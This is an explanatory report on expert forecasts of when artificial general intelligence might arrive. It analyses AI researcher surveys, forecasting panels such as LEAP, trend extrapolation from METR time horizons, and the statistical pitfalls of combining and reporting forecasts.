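# When AGI Might Arrive: What Experts Forecast, Why They Disagree, and How Naming Bottlenecks Differs from Hype and Dismissal

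## What an AGI forecast states, and what hype and dismissal mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. AI researchers, professional forecasters, heads of AI companies and their critics have published estimates of when it will arrive, ranging from 2027 to the second half of the century. People in the field call such an estimate a timeline, which is slightly misleading because the word suggests a single date. A complete forecast defines a milestone precisely enough that people could later agree whether it had happened, and gives the probability that it will happen by each of several dates.

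### The milestone

Forecasters use four main kinds of milestone. One, used in the large surveys of AI researchers, is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another, used in the same surveys, is full automation of labour, reached when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answers in 2023 were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, even though occupations are only bundles of tasks, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, guesses that respondents may have pictured a world that keeps human priests whatever machines can do, or may not have thought hard about the question.

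A narrower milestone covers only work a person can do through a computer. In 2023 the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil gave dates for AI able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Plumbing and surgery don't count, so an AI could reach this milestone while robots still lagged far behind.

The narrowest milestones concern AI research itself. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses the "Automated Coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A system that reaches this milestone might still be useless at other jobs, such as nursing. Forecasters care about it because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. If that process is fast,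 the broader milestones could follow soon after.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as at least matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and measures this with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. On its scale, where 100% means AGI, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. The definition is concrete, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that it does not settle whether giving good answers to prompts is enough to count as AGI.

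Forecasts that use the same term may also define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the US research organisation RAND, lists an older definition of HLMI under which machines need only carry out most professions as well as a typical person. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply. The review also distinguishes three events that people often conflate. First a capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it, then people build it into products and workflows, and later still it measurably changes productivity, employment or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right.

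If the bar for AGI is low enough, it has already arrived. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best models then available counted as AGI. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, would set the bar somewhat higher but concedes that the point is debatable.

### The spread of dates

Reducing a forecast to a single year leaves out much of the information in it, as three invented forecasters illustrate. Each gives the chance that the same milestone will have arrived by the end of the year shown.

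| | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 2% | 50% | 97% | over 99% |
| Omar | 25% | 50% | 63% | 77% |
| Ines | 30% | 46% | 53% | 65% |

Ruth and Omar have the same median date, 2035, meaning each thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived by then. A reporter who gave only that date would miss how much they disagree. A minister who asked whether to prepare for AGI by 2030 would hear a 2% chance from Ruth and a 25% chance from Omar. If 2040 passed without AGI, Ruth would have been badly wrong, because she gave that outcome only a 3% chance, while Omar gave it 37%.

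Ines's modal date, the single year she considers most likely, is 2029, but she gives it only 11%. The rest of her probability trails off over decades, so her median is 2038. Her median is the latest of the three, yet she gives the highest chance of AGI by 2030. If AGI had not arrived by the end of 2029, that would not refute her forecast, because she gives that outcome a 79% chance.

Real forecasts often have this lopsided shape because AGI cannot arrive before tomorrow but could arrive very late. Ord reproduces Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI might be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

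The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes the *Guardian* and other newspapers for comparing the group's old modal year with the output of its new model, a different kind of figure, and reporting the difference as a change of mind. The new output was calculated by setting every input to its median value, which can give a quite different date from the median of many simulated runs.

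The width of Omar's row shows his own uncertainty, while the gap between his row and Ruth's shows how much the two disagree, which is a lot even though their medians match. Averaging forecasts mixes uncertainty with disagreement. If twenty forecasters were each as sure as Ruth but had medians scattered from 2030 to 2070, their average would be a very wide curve. Forecasts with very different medians can also overlap a great deal, as Kokotajlo's, Cotra's and Erdil's did for remote work in 2023, because each drew such a wide curve. That overlap is part of Ord's argument that everyone should hold a wide range.

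### How people arrive at a date

Sarma and colleagues go through the methods and the faults of each. (Language models drafted most of the review's text; the four authors directed, checked and revised it.)

Surveys draw on people who know the technology, but those people have no track record of forecasting AGI. Changing how a question is framed can shift their answers by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared 95 predictions about AI and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

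Crowd forecasts and prediction markets pool many people's estimates. Some contributors are superforecasters, people with a tested record of accurate prediction, usually about politics and economics. That skill may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. Platforms also have to write questions that someone can eventually settle, which distorts what is being forecast. 80,000 Hours considers the AGI question on the forecasting site Metaculus both too strict, because it requires general robotic skill, and too lax, because it doesn't require the ability to complete long independent projects or come up with new scientific ideas.

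Trend extrapolation extends a measured trend into the future. The best-known example is the trend in the time horizon, a measure that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an AI agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the misreading that a two-hour horizon means the agent works alone for two hours.

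The method's weakness is that its forecasts depend on which doubling time the forecaster picks. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR evaluated in December 2025, had a horizon of nearly five hours. Going from five hours to a forty-hour working week requires three doublings. That would take 21 months at the old pace but 12 at a doubling every four months, the pace given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The forecaster must also assume that a trend based mostly on software tasks is informative about other work. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision.

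Models use equations for computing power, research labour and progress in software instead of a single trend line. Modellers have to write down their assumptions, and the forecasts depend heavily on them. The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. Changing just one, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, as Thomas Kwa notes in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Kwa's own model has only eight parameters, but Kwa calls the assumptions behind their values "basically educated guesses".

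That leaves individual judgement, which can draw on everything a forecaster knows, though outsiders can't follow the reasoning behind it. The heads of AI companies know the most about the next generation of models, but as 80,000 Hours notes, they also need to promote their work and raise money.

Over the past five years, surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues consider this shared direction one of the more reliable signals, but give low ratings to any specific year. The agreement is probably weaker evidence than it looks, since they also observe that forecasters and labs share social networks and incentives, and so may share errors. Track records cannot settle how much weight the agreement deserves, because AGI is a one-time event and no forecast of it has yet come due in a form that everyone accepts.

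### Hype, dismissal and bottlenecks

Scholars who write about AI hype mostly mean claims about products. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines hype as any claim about AI performance that lacks support from sound experiment or rigorous theory. By that definition every AGI forecast is hype, including forecasts for 2100. The philosopher Adriana Placani, quoted in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), describes hype as "misrepresentation and overinflation", which works better for forecasts but concerns what systems can do now. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) is closer to the subject of this report because it treats hype as over-promising about the future.

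The sensible test for a forecast is whether it is stronger than the evidence given for it. A claim that AGI is near is hype when it goes beyond that evidence, and a refusal to take the prospect seriously is dismissal when it does the same.

The date a forecast gives doesn't make it hype or dismissal. Helen Toner, formerly of OpenAI's board, recalls the older debate in an essay excerpted in *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" argued that extremely advanced AI might come within ten or twenty years and that people should start preparing. Opponents replied that there was no evidence it would come within, say, thirty years. Toner considers both positions perfectly sensible. But some opponents rejected the whole subject as "science fiction", which is dismissal because it gives no reason that evidence could test.

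An early date can be just as well supported. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up research at a leading AI company. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) inferred that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people in nearly every field, within a year. Few published dates are earlier. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, states the condition, calls the extrapolation naive and points to the evidence. Announcing the same date on confidence alone would be hype.

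A bottleneck claim is a claim that the lack of a specific ability, input or social process holds back AGI or its effects. Kwa's model contains the simplest argument for taking such claims seriously. If AI does a fraction *f* of research tasks almost instantly and people must still do the rest, research speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), because the tasks left to people set the pace. Automating half the tasks doubles the speed of research, automating 90% multiplies it by ten, and automating 99% multiplies it by a hundred.

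To make a useful bottleneck claim, a forecaster has to say what is missing, why present methods do not supply it, and what observation would show that the bottleneck is gone. "AI doesn't truly understand" covers only the first of these. The claim that AI lacks judgement about which work is worth doing can cover all three. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program checks the results, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This works well for code and mathematics, but much less well for choosing a research direction, where success is vague or slow to confirm. Experts can test whether the bottleneck remains by giving models work that needs judgement and marking the results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's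 capability update for November 2026, reports on tests of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and according to Newsroom America the staff found none of them useful. On that evidence, the bottleneck was still in place in late 2026.

Some economists' claim that extra research labour from AI would achieve little has fared worse. They argued that experiments need computing power, which clever software cannot replace. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reads the Anthropic assessment as showing that added AI labour produced a speed-up of about two times, without being held back by a shortage of computing power. Davidson thinks this rules out the strong form of the claim but leaves a milder form entirely plausible, in which the shortage limits progress later. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the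 evidence that METR had found most informative.

The test is the hardest part of such a claim to write. Once a test becomes famous, developers train their models towards it, and a pass may show only that they did so. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to resist memorisation, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored roughly 85% on the second version. Sarma and colleagues could not tell whether the score reflected better abstract reasoning or better adaptation to that kind of puzzle. After a model passes a forecaster's test, the forecaster can also name a new obstacle, which may be real. Readers can judge that change only if the forecaster wrote down the original test beforehand.

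## Surveys of AI researchers

Researchers have polled AI experts about human-level machines since at least 2009. By 2012, some people worried that superintelligence might be only decades away, while others treated the idea as science fiction. Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* to learn how their opinions were distributed. The median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The survey used the older definition of HLMI, which covers most professions rather than all of them.

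Other groups ran surveys in 2017, 2018 and 2019, but the most useful series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, because its questions have hardly changed. Katja Grace, who leads the series, lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2022 the group surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them answered. AI Impacts used the stricter definition of HLMI, which covers every task. The median forecast for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey (first published as 2059, before AI Impacts tidied its code and data), a change of only one year over a period that included the release of GPT-3. Over the same period, the median forecast for full automation of labour moved 28 years later, from 2136 to 2164.

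### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts asked again in October 2023, eleven months after ChatGPT came out. It added four more publication venues, and 2,778 researchers replied, which made this the largest survey of AI researchers up to then. Each person received only some of the questions. For HLMI, 1,714 people gave forecasts, and for full automation of labour 774 did. Both groups had instructions to think about feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is part of the job. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report these dates:

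| | 10% chance (2023) | 50% chance (2023) | 50% chance (2022) | 50% chance (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in just over a year. A change in respondents doesn't explain the shift, because researchers from the four new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two.

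Views on specific tasks moved far less. AI Impacts also asked about 39 tasks, from folding laundry to building a payment-processing website, and counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year of choosing to. Respondents gave 33 of them at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. For the 32 tasks also in the 2022 survey, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, though for 11 it moved later. Some gap between the shifts in the task dates and the general date is to be expected, because a task expected in eight years can't come forward by thirteen. Even so, it is hard to see how researchers who changed their forecasts for individual tasks so little could have reasoned their way to such a large change in the general date. That date probably reflects, in part, how impressive AI seemed to them in the autumn of 2023.

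Some of the answers also conflict. In their preprint, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) put the solution of a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away, in 2050. That is three years after 2047, when machines are supposed to have an even chance of doing every task better than people, including proving theorems. Different people answered the two questions, so perhaps no individual was inconsistent. But anyone who quotes 2047 as the field's considered view should know that it conflicts with the field's forecast for mathematics.

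### Why tasks and occupations come out 69 years apart

The gap between the two medians was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023, so it isn't specific to one round. AI Impacts assigned the two questions to different people at random, so the two groups should have held roughly the same views about AI, and the difference has to come from the questions. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the questions produce such different answers. The preprint lists several possible explanations, some of which can be tested with the survey's data.

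One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the other group may have been allowing for wars and bans. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 answers, allows a rough check. Around 2050, the combined forecast is just over 50% for HLMI and about 20% for full automation. If disruption explained the whole difference, respondents would have to think there was a 60% chance of science being derailed by then, since 40% of 50% is 20%. By 2110 the two forecasts are 80% and 50%, which implies a chance of derailment below 40%. But the chance that a permanent derailment has happened can't fall over time. A temporary one could stop affecting the forecasts by 2110, but it would still be surprising if AI researchers thought there was a 60% chance of one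 by mid-century, so the clause can explain only part of the gap.

Answers to a further question count against another possible explanation, that "occupations" made respondents think of physical work such as plumbing and "tasks" did not. AI Impacts asked the people in the full-automation group to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare practitioners with 56. Management and the arts came next, and the manual trades did not make the top five. It seems that AI researchers tended to think jobs like their own would be automated last. The answers also count against the guess by 80,000 Hours that respondents were picturing human priests.

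The naming exercise may partly explain why the full-automation group gave a later date. That group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then tried to think of the hardest job to automate, and only then gave a date for everything. The HLMI group went through none of these steps. "Every task" includes the hardest one, but people who haven't just been made to think of it may imagine something closer to "most tasks". If so, the later date is the more carefully considered one, which is a reason not to cite only the earlier one.

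The last possible explanation is that people answered a question about adoption despite the instructions. Adamczewski's plots fit this explanation but don't prove it. For 2080 and 2100, the answers on full automation split into two groups, one giving a probability near zero and the other near 100%, while the HLMI answers show no such split. This split would likely appear if some people were judging what machines could do and others whether society would ever hand over every job. It would also likely appear if people disagreed about whether machines could ever do every job.

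Two other questions in the survey bear on which date is closer to what researchers believe about the technology. AI Impacts asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same speed, the median answer would put human-level performance 19 years away, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This is weak support, because one area is an easier target than all of them together. The median respondent also gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. That suggests researchers expect a lag of less than thirty years between machines doing every task and machines doing every job, which would account for under half of the gap between the two forecasts.

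### From three answers to one curve

No respondent saw or drew a curve. AI Impacts asked for three numbers, in one of two ways. As AI Impacts explains on its page for the survey, half the HLMI group gave the number of years until they expected a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance, and the other half gave the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. The full-automation group answered in the same two ways, with 50 years in place of 40. Adamczewski lists the median answers:

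| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The two ways of asking gave different forecasts, though they should give the same one. People asked for a year put a 50% chance of HLMI 20 years away. People asked for a probability gave 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years. After the curve-fitting described below, the 50% dates are 17 and 34 years away respectively, or roughly 2040 and 2057. The same pattern appeared in 2016 and 2022. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts weights them equally to get the published date of 2047.

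The wording of the question therefore moves the forecast date by more than it moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the period in which ChatGPT was released. This is a good reason to trust the change between surveys more than the date in either one. AI Impacts used the same mixture of wordings in each round, so the 2060 and 2047 dates are comparable. In 2023, even the wording that produces later dates gave an earlier date than the two wordings combined had given in 2022.

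To combine the answers, AI Impacts first fits a full curve to each person's three points. It uses the gamma distribution, which starts at zero and has a long tail to the right, and chooses the distribution's two adjustable numbers to minimize the squared errors at the three points. A curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points, so the fitting changes some people's answers. Adamczewski shows one respondent who thought the milestone 90% likely within 150 years. The fitted curve puts it at 99.98%, which cuts that person's chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000.

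Then comes the averaging. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the milestone has arrived by year t, F₂(t) the second person's, and so on for N people, the combined forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] / N

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. So 2047 is the median of an averaged curve. It is not the date that the middle researcher gave.

Adamczewski redid both steps. Replacing the bent curves with curves that pass exactly through all three points left the combined forecast almost unchanged, but the method of averaging can change it a great deal. Suppose five researchers put the chance of full automation by 2050 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 80% and 95%. The mean is about 37% and the median is 5%, and neither describes the group well. The real answers for mid-century look somewhat like this, with most people near zero and a minority far above.

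There is no obviously correct alternative. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities fails because a few people entered enormous numbers, which push the mean answer for an even chance of full automation to about 784,000 years. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more weight. For one forecast of 0.1% and one of 10%, it returns about 1%, while the ordinary mean returns about 5%. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the whole result zero, and many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%. Adamczewski chose the median, with "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean.

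Adamczewski's other large change was to pool the HLMI and full-automation answers, with equal weight, on the ground that both questions ask about the same event:

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, by the mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation, by the mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, by the median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's run of the original method gives 2110 for full automation, slightly earlier than the published 2116. Pooling accounts for almost all of the move from 2047 to 2073. Using the median mostly narrows the spread. It also removes the absurd-looking 2843, which appears because people who put the chance near zero for centuries hold the average down.

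If one of the two groups misunderstood its question, the pooled date of 2073 partly reflects that mistake. The argument for pooling is practical. People will quote a single number anyway, and at present they quote the earlier one. Of seven articles Adamczewski found that cited either result, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. Pooling at least stops writers from picking the answer they like. Still, Adamczewski would rather people quoted two points, a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, than a single date.

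No version of the curve shows how much the researchers disagree. For the pooled milestone, a quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. The narrow band around the published curve shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how much individual forecasts vary. It shrank in 2023 only because more people answered. A band wide enough to hold 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart. The researchers seem unaware of how much they disagree. When AI Impacts asked how far they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and 10% said "a lot".

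### The December 2024 survey

AI Impacts sent out the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. More than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences took part. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their median date for AI solving an unsolved maths problem of the Millennium Prize kind was about 2054, slightly later than the median in 2023. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

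That is one question out of many, and researchers may have done better on others. But it does show how outdated answers in this field can become after a delay of 21 months. This is the newest large survey in the series, but respondents answered it in December 2024, before METR had published its first time horizons. The HLMI date shifted by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, after one surprising year, so the December 2024 answers are a poor guide to what the same people would say two surprising years later.

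### Who answers

AI Impacts' respondents are people who recently published at a major AI venue and agreed to fill in a long questionnaire. Sarma and colleagues warn that such samples may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts checked for this in 2023 and found that most groups it could identify had responded at similar rates. That eases the concern about who chose to respond, but it can't correct for who goes into AI research in the first place.

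In the 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. The difference between them and North American graduates appeared in all three rounds, and no one has a good explanation for it. The 11-year gap is nearly as large as the shift in the overall forecast between 2022 and 2023, so a conference that drew more of its authors from Asia could make that forecast earlier without anyone changing their mind.

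The differences between professions are even larger. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to American adults and to staff at Anthropic, the AI company that published the study. They found that 39% of the public and 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

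One explanation is that Anthropic's staff know more. They work with the newest models, and 59% of them said that AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less, compared with 26% of members of the public who use AI at work. Another is that people who think AI will change everything soon are more likely to apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that their shares will be worth more if they are right. Both are surely true to some degree, and a survey taken at a single moment can't separate them. Forecast dates also don't simply get earlier as expertise in AI increases. On one question about long software tasks, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from AI experts and 2037 from the public.

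### A survey about method

People who think AGI is far off often cite a different survey, which contains no dates. It was part of a study by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which brought together 24 experienced researchers to review 17 AI topics. The survey had 475 respondents, and according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), 76% of them thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI.

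This is an opinion about how AGI could be built, and it fits with both early and late forecasts. Someone can hold it and expect AGI in 2032 because they expect a new idea in 2029, while someone who thinks scaling will work can expect AGI in 2060 because the chips and power stations will take decades to build. The result is also compatible with the AI Impacts median of 2047, which leaves more than twenty years to invent something new.

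The 76% figure is also incomplete as a bottleneck claim. It shows that most respondents thought something was missing, but not what was missing or what they would accept as a sign that it had been found. The meaning of "current approaches" was changing in March 2025, as labs put much more effort into reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which some researchers would call more scaling and others a new method. Respondents who chose "unlikely" with only bigger language models in mind have not been shown wrong by anything reinforcement learning has achieved since. Those who meant to include it made a much bolder prediction, but the 76% combines both groups.

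## Forecasting panels: LEAP and Metaculus

Each AI Impacts survey records what a sample of researchers thought over a few months, and respondents aren't rewarded for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 partly to address these limitations. The institute sends the same people five or six questions about once a month, plans to continue for at least three years, and awards prizes for accuracy. On Metaculus, anyone can make a forecast and change it at any time. In 2026, the median AGI dates from LEAP and Metaculus were about twenty years apart.

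### How LEAP works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three waves of surveys. The panel had 339 experts: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute looked for experts a government might consult, such as highly cited authors and staff at leading labs. It also recruited 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Panellists give written reasons with their forecasts, and they produced 1.7 million words over the three waves. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

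Experts receive up to $2,000 a year for answering, plus any prizes. Under the scoring rules for the prizes, panellists can expect their best score when they report what they believe. For example, a panellist's 25th percentile is a figure they think has a 25% chance of proving too high, so the rules penalise an overestimate three times as heavily as an underestimate of the same size. This probably does little for forecasts of AGI dates, since a prize for a 2050 forecast won't be awarded any time soon.

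Only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's sampling lists took part, so the panel may not represent the experts the institute wanted to survey. About 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people expect AGI soon, compared with 14% of those invited. Staff of the top AI labs were underrepresented, making up 18% of those invited but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the results hardly changed. They also found only small differences between the four professions. This is surprising given the large gap between Anthropic's staff and the public, though LEAP's industry group covers many companies and its economists already work on AI or are near the top of their field.

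### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

On many LEAP questions each person gives a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. As AI Impacts does, the institute fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, but it also works out how much of the resulting spread comes from disagreement. The variance of the pooled curve, a standard measure of its spread, splits exactly into two parts:

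total variance = average of the individuals' own variances + variance of the individuals' mean forecasts

Suppose two panellists forecast the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. One forecast has a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 8 points, and the other has a mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 12 points. The variances of their forecasts are 8² = 64 and 12² = 144, which average 104. Each mean is 10 points from the joint mean of 20%, so the variance between the panellists is 10² = 100. The total variance is therefore 204. The panellists' individual uncertainty accounts for 51% of it, and the disagreement between them accounts for 49%.

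The real panel's answers to that question split 53% to 47%. Across all the questions in the first three waves that allowed ranges, uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%. If the panellists all came to share the same central forecast but stayed as unsure as before, about half the variance would remain, and its square root, the standard deviation, would shrink by only 30%.

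The split is less precise than it looks. The extremes affect the variance most, but three percentiles contain almost no information about them, so the fitted curve is a guess there. The questions also concerned things like electricity use and drug sales, and forecasts of AGI dates may not divide in the same way.

The experts' written reasons suggest that much of their disagreement is about how to interpret facts that everyone accepts. One expert thought that nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release justified expecting rapid progress over the next five years. Another called the progress over nearly the same period "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems. More information about the past might not resolve their disagreement.

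### The panel's date for AGI

In the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI directly. It defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, across all sectors, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
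- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This definition is less demanding than HLMI in some ways, since it excludes physical work and up to a tenth of non-physical tasks, and lets the system cost more than a human worker. It is more demanding in another way, because the system must outperform a professional who is better than 90% of their colleagues. It also covers every occupation, so a single occupation in which AI still fell short would delay AGI, even if AI had overtaken people in all the others.

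LEAP's panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming it does. The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also put the probability at 80%, and the year at 2047.

The year 2050 comes with a condition that is easy to lose, and the institute leaves it out of its own heading. It is the median date only if AGI comes before 2100, and the experts give a 20% chance that it won't. To get the overall chance by any year, multiply the conditional chance by 80%:

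| By | Chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | about 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | about 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | about 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The typical expert puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2050 below 50%. If the overall chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057. For superforecasters, the same calculation gives a chance of about 40% by 2047.

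The overall median of 2057 is ten years later than the AI Impacts date for HLMI, even though AI Impacts ran its survey in 2023 and included physical work. This gap is weak evidence that experts have grown more sceptical, because the two projects asked different people about different milestones and combined the answers differently. Wording alone moved the AI Impacts date by 17 years.

The overall figures are approximate because 80% and 50% are both medians, and they may come from different people. Three invented panellists show what can go wrong:

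| | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 95% | 50% | 48% |
| Tomas | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Priya | 30% | 90% | 27% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 27% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the three people's actual beliefs is 27%. The shortcut would be exact if ranking the panellists by how sure they were that AGI would come gave the same order as ranking them by how soon they expected it. The real panel probably tends toward this pattern, since a person impressed by recent progress is likely to give both a high probability and an early year. If so, 40% is about right, but confirming that would require the individual answers.

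### A vote share reported as a probability

The AGI forecast is strictly a forecast of a panel vote. Most of the panel might not agree that AGI exists until several years after it arrives, or they might declare it too early. An earlier LEAP question about a future vote caused a more serious problem.

In the first wave, panellists read descriptions of three possible worlds at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant and can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that would take a person up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it competes with the best human minds and can surpass them. It can finish years of research in days, weeks or months and write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and household robots can repair plumbing.

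LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as the chance that the average expert gave the scenario, and offered it as evidence that experts expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies. But a predicted vote share differs from a probability. For example, a pollster may expect a candidate to take 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

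Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked through its consequences. Take an expert who really does think that rapid progress has a 23% chance. Suppose this expert expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, figures close to titotal's own. The expected share of the vote is

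0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% = 35%

The institute scores such answers by squared error, which rewards people for giving the average of the outcomes they foresee, so this expert should answer 35%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the result in the more likely case.

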